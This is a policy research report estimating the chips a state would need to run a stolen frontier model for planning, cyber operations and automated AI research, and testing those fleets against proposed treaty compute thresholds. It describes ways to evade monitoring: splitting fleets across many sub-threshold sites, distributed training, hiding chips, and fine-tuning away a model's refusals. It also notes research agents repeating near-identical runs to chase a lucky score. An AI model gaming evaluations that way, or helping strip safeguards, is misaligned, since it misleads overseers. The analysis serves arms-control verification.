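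Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs and serves models. If a stolen model has an unusual design, the thief needs that code first, and the model may help less with writing it than its other abilities suggest.

Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5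 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't follow the reasoning.

Even if the estimate is right, it can't be used to predict what a state would achieve with a stolen model. Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and most of its spending on computing that year went to research and training. A state with the same model and a hundredth of the chips would have a very different research programme.

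### The agents of 1,000 researchers

OpenAI's spending offers a way to estimate how many chips the AI researchers need when people direct them. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so 1,000 such researchers would use $2.4 million. A thief pays the running cost, not the list price. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic's gross margin is between 40% and 80%. At 60%, the running cost of the $2.4 million would be $960,000. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024, or $47 a day:

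$960,000 ÷ $47 ≈ 20,000 H100-equivalents

The running cost already includes idle chips, so this calculation doesn't need to adjust for utilisation. An 80% margin would imply a fleet of 10,000 chips, and a 40% margin would imply 31,000.

The median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users consume. A tenth of the researchers used at least $23,000 a day each, so the average is above $3,200 even if everyone else used as little as the figures allow. If spending follows a lognormal curve, a common shape for very uneven quantities, the average is about $11,000 and the fleet grows to 97,000.

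On the other hand, a company-wide margin probably understates the markup on agents' work, because most of the tokens are cached history, which chips process with little computation. AISI's 100-million-token cyber runs each cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If running the stolen model costs three times DeepSeek's list price, the same run would cost under $4, about a twenty-fourth of the Opus price. Applying that ratio to OpenAI's researchers gives about 2,100 H100-equivalents at the median and 10,000 at the lognormal average. These estimates assume that OpenAI's prices carry a similar markup and that DeepSeek doesn't sell at a loss.

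Fleet size can also be estimated from the number of agents, without using prices. According to The Rundown AI, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which is 45.6 hours, or 1.9 agents running around the clock. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would use 1,900 agents. These would need about 1,200 H100-equivalents if each agent ran at 10 tokens per second, or 5,800 at 50 tokens per second.

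The estimates from these methods differ by a factor of up to 80. Some of OpenAI's agents may use larger models, or far more text per hour than the recorded coding sessions behind the estimate of 10 tokens per second. The spending estimates also depend on which chip's price is used, because newer chips cost less per unit of arithmetic. At the B200 price behind SemiAnalysis' figures, these estimates would be two to three times higher. About 10,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable middle figure, but 1,000 and 100,000 are both possible.

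The figure will also soon be out of date. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) finds that the value of agents' work for the company's researchers has recently grown at that pace. The median value was only about $600 a day in mid-August.

### Why experiments may need more chips

An agent can start a compute-heavy experiment by writing a short piece of text. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher told it in a fairly vague prompt to find the right settings, choose suitable GPUs and launch the run. An agent might use only a few thousand tokens to choose the settings for a run that can occupy hundreds of chips for days.

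Published tests give an idea of how large such runs are. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new training method. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, has a pretraining task with models of up to 2.5 billion parameters, and one run of it takes 18,432 H100-hours. One run of an OpenRSI reinforcement-learning task, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, takes 20,864 H100-hours. Both OpenRSI runs are small compared with the training of a frontier model.

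Suppose 1,000 agents each carry out one project a week, and each project takes the 3,000 GPU-hours that Owen and Bye allowed. If the GPUs are H100s and run all week, the experiments need

1,000 × 3,000 ÷ 168 ≈ 18,000 H100-equivalents

Running the 1,000 agents at 10 tokens per second each takes about 600 H100-equivalents, so the experiments need 30 times as many chips as the agents. If ten agents share each project, the experiments need 1,800, or three times as many as the agents. If every agent runs OpenRSI's reinforcement-learning task once a week, the experiments need 124,000. The number of experiments per agent is the most important input, and it is a guess. Agents that spent their time reasoning at 50 tokens per second would need 3,000 H100-equivalents, more than the experiments need when ten agents share a project.

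Experiments on the stolen model itself are harder to fit into a small fleet. Under a common training method, each parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory: two for the weight, two for the gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Five trillion parameters would take 80 TB, which fills the memory of 1,000 H100s before the model has processed any text. Running the same model takes as few as 48 H100s. Researchers can use much less memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. This is enough to remove refusals but may not be enough to test a new way of training the whole model.

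### Why a limit on training would still apply

A state that steals a model skips one large training run, but the experiments needed to improve the model are training runs too. A treaty that limits training would therefore catch some of them at declared sites, depending on how low the limit is. A training limit can restrict automated research more than any other use of a stolen model, because the state can use the model for military planning or cyber operations without any further training.

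The limit would not catch everything. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate attempts at tasks, which an inspector could mistake for ordinary use of the model. Small experiments might also be legal.

Researchers who can't run one experiment tend to run another. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed GPUs to other models. A treaty that banned large experiments could similarly leave the chips busy with smaller ones.

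### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

How much those smaller experiments would achieve is disputed. If enough clever agents can make progress with few experiments, a state could use most of its fleet to run agents. Otherwise, the number of chips available for experiments limits the pace of research, however many agents the state runs.

Economists describe this kind of question with a formula. Taking research labour and experimental computing as equally important at the start, progress is

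progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ determines how easily AI researchers and computing for experiments can replace each other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If the state adds an unlimited number of AI researchers but no more computing for experiments, the limit on progress depends heavily on this elasticity. At 0.5, progress cannot exceed twice its original pace. At 0.83 the limit is 32 times, and at 1 or above there is no limit.

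The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is still uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it from the staff and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, the elasticity was about 2.6, so researchers could easily replace computing. The other version assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, and the elasticity fell to roughly zero, so researchers could barely replace computing. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to show which version is right, and none of the companies had automated researchers at the time.

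Past discoveries are evidence for substitution. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimates the computing used to develop each. Half would have been possible on hardware no larger than eight H100s, and Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But the catalogue omits the many ideas that other groups tried without success, and large developers then checked the successful ones at a scale that eight H100s could not have reached. Barnett also found that computing requirements doubled each year among the innovations that used significant resources.

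A small fleet could make more progress if its experiments were better chosen. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew conclusions, and a fixed coding agent carried out the work. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts' attempts on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the advantage carried over to a whole research programme, about 8,000 chips directed by the model would give as much progress as 18,000 directed by people.

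Nobody has shown that it carries over. In Owen and Bye's test, the models had to match a recent human-invented training method that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both also repeated nearly identical runs to try for a lucky score, which is a poor use of scarce chips. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but both models still fell short of it.

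Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result in July when they gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and did all the engineering without help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One cause was the agents' weak awareness of their resources.

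These results are compatible with Jaffe and Sherburn's, because choosing the next experiment on a set task is a narrower skill than finding an idea worth testing, and Owen and Bye's main test did not include Opus 5.5. But a state with a stolen model would need the skill of finding good ideas to avoid running a large number of experiments. With today's models, it would need human researchers to supply many of those ideas.

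Even so, in a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier agents. This suggests that agents can replace some experiments at the margin for a team that already has plenty of computing and staff, but it is weak evidence about a team with hardly any chips. OpenAI calls computing "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

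### The AI Futures Project's copy counts

The best-known published numbers for an automated research workforce come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person.

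In the scenario, China steals the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2, in February 2027 and has a huge cluster of chips to run them on. The stolen model keeps China in the race but doesn't put it ahead, because OpenBrain has Agent-3 a month later.

Running 200,000 copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model would take about 120,000 H100-equivalents at 10 tokens per second each, or 600,000 at 50. The September workforce of 300,000 copies of Agent-4 would need about 9 million, if each copy writes 500 tokens per second. That speed is 50 times a person's, assuming that a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, which is little more than a guess. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Better chips would reduce the number needed, but hardly to a number that a state could run in secret.

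The scenario also assumes that the need to run experiments limits progress. The Agent-3 workforce speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold. The Agent-4 workforce speeds it up about 50-fold, even though its 300,000 copies, working at 50 times human speed, are equivalent to 15 million researchers. A thief with far fewer chips for experiments would get less out of each copy.

These numbers are assumptions in a story, and the project has since changed its dates. Before November 2026, even the author with the earliest forecast saw only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all the authors think this will probably happen in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. If they are right, the weak research judgement that limits a stolen model today could disappear within about a year.

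### The research fleet

The table puts the estimates on the same scale as those for planning and cyber operations. The token-based estimates have the same uncertainty from chip throughput as before.

| Work | Assumed load | Fleet in H100-equivalents | Range | Range on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A problem like Navier–Stokes, no experiments | 10,000 agents for 88 hours, 50 written tokens per second each | 30,000 | 3,700–30,000 | 10,000 |
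| Agents for 1,000 human researchers | $11,000 of AI each per day at list prices | 10,000 | 1,200–97,000 | 1,000–100,000 |
| Experiments for 1,000 agents | One project each per week, 3,000 GPU-hours per project | 18,000 | 1,800–124,000 | 1,000–100,000 |

A state could run a smaller programme with 1,000 H100-equivalents, using 60 for 100 agents and 940 for experiments. The 940 would be enough for about 50 projects a week of the size that Owen and Bye allowed, or eight of OpenRSI's larger runs. The state could probably find ways to make the stolen model run on less computing power or perform better at particular tasks. It could not retrain the whole model by the common method, because the weights and the data needed for training would fill the memory of every chip it had.

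Such a programme would fall steadily further behind a developer with a million chips. But if a treaty had stopped the developer's research, even slow progress could put the state ahead.

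## Is the fleet needed for a given result growing or shrinking?

The fleet a state needs for a fixed result, such as auditing a set of programs as well as Anthropic can today, is shrinking to roughly a third of its size each year. The fleet it needs to keep up with its rivals is probably almost tripling each year. A declaration threshold chosen in December 2026 could therefore be far too high by 2029 to cover a state that wants a fixed result, but it could still work for one that is trying to keep up with its rivals.

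### Why the best results take more computing

Developers have improved models partly by making them larger and having them generate more tokens per task. Toby Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years, the largest models' parameter counts grew 4,000-fold and the tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. On average, parameter counts grew about 3.3-fold a year and tokens per task about 5-fold, although some newer models are smaller than their predecessors.

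In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and programming. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year. Tokens generally became cheaper, but each small gain at the frontier took so many more of them that the total cost still rose.

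Agents that work for hours or days increase the computing power needed. Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is about what a human engineer costs. Ord warns that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that the true costs could be several times lower. The method also tends to overstate the hourly cost, because it divides a spending limit high enough for the longest tasks a model completes by the length of the shorter tasks at which it succeeds half the time. Longer tasks clearly cost more in total, but there is only weak evidence that each hour of work is getting more expensive.

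### Why the same result takes less

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. On the science test, it fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For programming, they had too few models to be sure that the price fell at all.

The number of chips a thief needs would fall more slowly than the price. Part of the price drop came from competition between sellers, which doesn't matter to a state that runs its own copy. Another part came from chips that do more arithmetic per dollar, an improvement of about 30% a year. That doesn't change the number of H100-equivalents needed, because the unit measures arithmetic. After removing both effects, Gundlach and colleagues were left with a factor of about 3 a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to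 6.8 on the science test. This is the best available estimate of how fast a fleet can shrink.

Earlier estimates were much higher. Epoch AI once estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. It compared prices per token, so the estimate left out the extra tokens that newer models use.

Newer models can also use fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

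Chips are improving in ways that the H100-equivalent doesn't capture. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier. Li's measure, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also accounts for memory and the links between chips. This gain overlaps with the factor of 3 from Gundlach and colleagues, so the two shouldn't be multiplied.

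Nvidia advertises larger improvements. It reports that its GB300 racks deliver up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200 servers on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that its next generation, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times as much again at 160 tokens per second per user. These are Nvidia's best cases, and a state that can wait for its results would probably gain less.

Smaller models are also catching up with older, larger ones. Puri compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a fixed, fairly low average score on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Both sources caution that developers may have tuned small models to the tests. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that models below some size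 may not work well as general agents.

The state can't apply all these reductions to the stolen model. Better chips and serving software reduce the fleet needed to run it, but the state can benefit from smaller models only by waiting for someone to release a suitable one or by distilling one from its stolen copy, which is a form of training.

### Ord's case that stolen weights are losing value

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the shift towards longer thinking makes weights less worth stealing. Ord starts from reports that training ever larger models on more text was bringing only modest gains. If developers instead improve results by using more computing each time a model answers, a thief would need that computing as well as the weights to get much of the model's ability. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much computing for inference on a task can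 improve performance by the same amount as using 3 to 10 times as much for pretraining.

Ord then considers a case in which training stops growing at about the level of GPT-5 while inference per task rises 100-fold. A thief avoids the cost of training but pays the full cost of inference, which now makes up most of the total, so free weights save relatively little. The same chips can also do only 1% as many tasks:

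tasks per day = tokens the fleet writes per day ÷ tokens per task

Running the assumed 5-trillion-parameter model, 1,000 H100-equivalents generate about 1.4 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 14,000 tasks of 100,000 tokens, but only 140 tasks of 10 million tokens each.

Ord makes an exception for anyone who needs only a few hard tasks done, such as finding the information needed to make a chemical or biological weapon. That person can use perhaps 100,000 times the usual amount of inference on each task, and so get results that would otherwise require a better model. More models are therefore dangerous if misused. However, current methods often reach a point where more inference doesn't help.

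The argument depends on where developers use the extra inference. They could let a model reason for a long time during development, then train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning. Google DeepMind did this repeatedly with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its final version had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it played without searching, which is still professional level. A thief who took weights like these would get much of the ability without needing the computing power for the search. Ord doubts that the method will work as well for language models. But the fall from 43 million tokens to 5 million on FrontierMath suggests that developers are already building into the weights some of the ability that once required long reasoning.

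The claim about value is also weaker under a treaty. Ord compares stealing weights with paying to train a model, but a state that has agreed to a limit on training can't openly train a model beyond that limit at any price. Its alternative is to have a weaker model think for longer, which may not be good enough. More thinking probably wouldn't close a gap as wide as the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Firefox test. The effect on the number of tasks a fleet can do doesn't depend on what the weights are worth.

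### The argument applied to the three uses

Extra thinking seems to help little with drafting military plans, since it barely changed GPT-6 Astra's score on mission analysis. Sorting intercepts fits Ord's main argument much better. Reading 10 million messages a day takes about 400 H100-equivalents. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens about each message would take about 7,000 more. Most agencies would reserve the reasoning for a small share of the messages.

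Cyber operations fit both the argument and the exception. A 100-fold rise in tokens per program would increase the fleet needed to audit a nation's software from 4,700 H100-equivalents to 470,000, which would put the audit out of reach for almost any state. But a state could search just two important programs that thoroughly in a month with about 470 H100-equivalents. That fleet would still be small, though about ten times what is needed to run a single copy of the model.

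For AI research, the same rise would mean that a fleet of agents serving 1,000 human researchers could serve only ten, but it would not change the number of chips needed for a given set of experiments. A few hard tasks can still require a large fleet. The estimated fleet for the Navier–Stokes problem alone was about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

### Matching today's frontier or keeping up with rivals

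*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why a fixed result can become cheaper without weaker competitors catching up. Greater efficiency lets more people reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), but it also lets everyone get more from the same budget (the "performance effect"), and those with the largest budgets stay ahead. The paper covers the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to running a model.

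Being ahead matters most when one side's gain is the other's loss. An attacker looking for software flaws has to find ones that defenders have missed, so it needs more chips if the defenders get more. In other work, perhaps including translating routine messages, a model can be good enough that further improvement adds little. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a user with a fixed inference budget could fall behind the best models at first but catch up later, once the budget is enough to run the largest of them. That result concerns how well a model predicts text, and a user who catches up on this measure could still lose a contest against someone running many more copies.

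The table projects both quantities over three years, starting from the 4,700 H100-equivalents for the national audit. The first two projections keep the quality of the audit fixed. One counts only better chips, at the 1.8-fold annual gain implied by Li's figures, and assumes that the state can buy them. The other uses the threefold gain from Gundlach and colleagues. The last projection assumes that the state has to expand its fleet 2.5-fold a year to keep up with defenders, which is how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The starting point is an estimate, and all three projections assume that past rates will continue.

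| End of year | Today's audit, better chips only | Today's audit, all efficiency gains | Keeping up with defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4,700 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| 2027 | 2,700 | 1,600 | 12,000 |
| 2028 | 1,500 | 520 | 29,000 |
| 2029 | 850 | 170 | 73,000 |

Suppose a treaty set a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents per site, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the state keeps its whole fleet at one site, all three projections start well above the threshold. With all the efficiency gains, the fleet needed for today's audit drops below the threshold during 2028, and by the end of 2029 it is only about a sixth of the permitted size. With better chips alone, it drops below the threshold during 2029. The fleet needed to keep up with defenders stays far above the threshold throughout.

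A treaty meant to prevent today's audit would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year, to 37 H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. That is fewer than five servers, so inspectors would have to register many harmless sites. If the aim is only to stop a state from matching the leading companies, the original threshold could stay.

A treaty could change these rates. If it capped rivals' fleets, a state would no longer need to expand its own to keep up. Limits on training would delay smaller, more efficient models, so the fleet needed for a fixed result would shrink more slowly. Without limits, rivals could increase their lead faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

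### How quickly a stolen model ages

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a rough idea of how fast a stolen model falls behind. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, and the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, between January and May 2026. Four months may be an underestimate, because gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months at the average pace. For cyber abilities, the lag was 6 to 7 months in October.

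After about half a year, a state could probably download a model as good as the one it stole. A model taken before its release would stay ahead for longer. China could also turn to its own models, which Epoch AI found had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The advantage from a single theft is therefore temporary, and a state that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to steal again or do its own research.

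A limit on training would make a stolen model become outdated more slowly. If no one could legally train a better model, open-weight developers would also struggle to match the stolen one, and a model taken shortly before the limit took effect could stay near the frontier for years. Meanwhile, better chips and serving software would keep reducing the fleet needed to run it.

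## Would the fleet fall below the thresholds in proposed treaties?

A state could run a stolen model for years without reaching any limit on training, but limits on hardware apply to chips however they are used. The lowest proposed hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents, a third of the 48 H100s needed to hold one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model. However, these limits apply to a single site or connected cluster rather than to a country's total, so a state could try to stay under them by spreading its fleet over many small sites.

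### Limits on training operations

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would ban a run of that size.

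The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters. Running a finished model leaves its parameters unchanged, so inference doesn't count towards the treaty's total. A thousand H100s could therefore run inference at full speed without adding to that total, even though they would perform 10^24 operations in 12 days.

Retraining the stolen model would count toward the draft treaty's thresholds. For models that existed before the treaty, the draft requires monitoring once further training reaches 10^22 operations and bans further training above 10^23. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. If the 5-trillion-parameter model has about 150 billion active parameters, the same proportion as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a state could train it on about 11 billion tokens before monitoring was required. Removing the model's refusals would take far less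 training.

Two other proposals have limits that could cover inference. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* regulates anyone "developing or using" a model that took more than 10^21 operations to train, and places a moratorium on models above 10^24. If the moratorium also covers use, running a stolen frontier model would break the treaty even on a single server. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 on the total operations behind any output, including those used to train the model. A model that took more than that to train would exceed the cap with its first token. Under either rule, inspectors would still have to find the chips and work out which model was running on them.

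### Three proposed limits on hardware

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. Of those four, the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues limits only training, while the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's essay also limit hardware. Dividing each hardware limit by 990 trillion operations per second converts it into H100-equivalents.

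| Proposal | Limit on hardware | In H100-equivalents | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | 16 | Registration and monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path*, lower limit | 10^17 operations per second | 101 | Licence |
| *A Narrow Path*, upper limit | 10^19 operations per second | 10,100 | Prohibition |
| Aguirre, lower limit | 10^18 operations per second | 1,010 | Reporting |
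| Aguirre, upper limit | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | Prohibition |

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, applies the 10^17 limit to cloud providers and data centres, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Aguirre's limits, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, apply to how fast a model runs, so his proposal is the only one of the three aimed directly at inference.

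A limit in operations per second is ambiguous unless the treaty also gives the precision. Aguirre equates 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. Reaching that rate at 16 bits would take about 440 B200s, so the figure of 100 probably assumes 4-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by multiplying a chip's operations per second by their precision in bits. A chip that does four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16 therefore gets the same score at both precisions.

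It is also unclear how Aguirre's limit would apply to a fleet. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* treats a model's speed as roughly the speed of the cluster running it. One copy on 48 H100s performs at most 4.8 × 10^16 operations per second, about a twentieth of the lower limit. If each copy counted separately, a fleet of any size could stay below that limit. Aguirre would also require remote permission for chips in any cluster that has high-speed links and can perform 10^18 operations per second, but copies of a model don't need high-speed links to one another.

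### Why MIRI chose 16

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to fit their limits on training. They calculate that this many chips, running at 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train small models but would find it impractical to train a prohibited one.

They also wanted a limit that wouldn't affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find, but they accept that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100s.

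None of these reasons concerns the use of an existing model. Scher and colleagues write that their framework focuses on preventing training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They add that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments must control inference as well as training. If a stolen frontier model were already that dangerous, a treaty would have to control both from the start.

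### How a memory limit affects a stolen model

The original draft limited only arithmetic. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how an evader could exploit this by setting up thousands of small groups of chips, each below 16 H100-equivalents, and connecting them over the internet to train one model. The draft already banned this, but if a site were discovered, the evader could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

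In April 2026, after simulating such networks, MIRI's researcher added a second test. A cluster now needs registration if it exceeds 16 H100s in either arithmetic capacity or accelerator memory (1,280 GB). Each group of chips must hold the model it is training, or its share of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB holds at most 80 billion parameters. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and makes an evader use five times as many sites.

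The post does not cover inference, so the effect on a thief has to be estimated from model sizes. These suggest that the memory limit makes little difference to a state running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since the 865 GB file fits under the limit with about 400 GB to spare. A cluster of sixteen H100s, eight H200s or four B300s would be legal without registration.

A 5-trillion-parameter model would not fit, because its 4-bit weights take about 2.7 TB, twice the limit. If a quarter of the memory stays free for the KV cache, the largest model that fits has about 1.8 trillion parameters. Rounding the 5-trillion-parameter model's weights to 2 bits would shrink them to 1.25 TB, but this would probably make the model much less accurate and leave almost no room for the cache.

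The change matters most for chips with a lot of memory but little computing power. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market under US export controls, has 96 GB of memory but does only about 15% as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. Forty H20s could hold the 5-trillion-parameter model with room for its cache, yet they count as only 6 H100-equivalents. Under the original draft, a state could have kept all 40 in one room without telling anyone, whereas the new limit allows only 13 H20s.

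This deduction is weakest in its assumption about the stolen model's size. If Benjamin and Lawrence's figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 is right, that model would fit under the limit. A state could also keep the weights in ordinary server memory, which the limit doesn't cover. At the speeds estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model three times as large would then take 120 to 240 milliseconds per token for one conversation, so each server could run about one slow agent.

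### Each use against each limit

The table compares the estimated fleets with the arithmetic limits, assuming the state keeps each fleet at one site. "Probably" means that part of the range lies on the other side of the limit. The last column gives the smallest number of sites across which the state could split a fleet of H100s and keep each site within MIRI's limit.

| Use | Fleet in H100-equivalents (range) | MIRI, 16 | *A Narrow Path*, 101 | Aguirre, 1,010 | Sites of 16 |
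|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H100s | 16 | At the limit | Below | Below | 1 |
| One copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model on H100s | 48 (48–88) | Above | Below | Below | 3 |
| Headquarters staff | 210 (50–3,000) | Above | Probably above | Probably below | 14 |
| War-gaming | 700 (50–7,000) | Above | Probably above | Probably below | 44 |
| Intercepts and imagery | 1,200 (50–46,000) | Above | Probably above | Too close to call | 75 |
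| Cyber campaign like that of 2025 | 130 (50–260) | Above | Too close to call | Below | 9 |
| 1,000 cyber agents | 600 (120–3,000) | Above | Above | Probably below | 38 |
| Audit of a nation's software | 4,700 (470–23,000) | Above | Above | Probably above | 294 |
| Agents for 1,000 AI researchers | 10,000 (1,200–97,000) | Above | Above | Above | 625 |
| Experiments for 1,000 agents | 18,000 (1,800–124,000) | Above | Above | Above | 1,125 |
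| A problem like Navier–Stokes | 30,000 (3,700–30,000) | Above | Above | Above | 1,875 |

The results for the limit of 16 are the most reliable, because even if well-tuned new hardware cut a fleet to a fifth of its estimated size, the state would still need enough chips to hold a copy of the model. The same cut could bring several of the military and cyber fleets below the limits of 101 or 1,010. A limit of about 1,000 would cover large research programmes but miss much of the military and cyber work.

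A treaty might also start with higher limits and lower them in stages. There is an example in the notes to a version of MIRI's treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. States would first have 10 days to declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents, and then 30 days for those above 10,000. Most of the fleets in the table would be below both limits. However, according to the notes, a staged start might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

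### A registered fleet might still be allowed to run the model

Crossing MIRI's limit would lead to monitoring, but registered data centres could still run old models. Monitors would start by checking whether the chips were doing inference or training. Unless the treaty also restricted which models a state could run, a state might register its whole fleet and run the stolen model there as permitted inference.

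A state that declared its fleet would risk exposure. Koopmanschap and Barten list rerunning declared work as one possible check, and inspectors would need the weights to do that. The inspectors might then discover the theft or learn what the military was using the model for. The state would therefore have reasons to hide its fleet even if the treaty allowed inference.

Other proposals to slow AI development also allow inference, and some require it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring American companies to use at least 70% of their computing for inference for outside customers, or 100% during a full pause. Auditors would check that the inference was for customers. This would restrict a company's research, but it would not reveal what a foreign state was doing with a stolen copy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests a broader scope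 for verification, which could include how people use a model and the size and speed of the computing behind that use.

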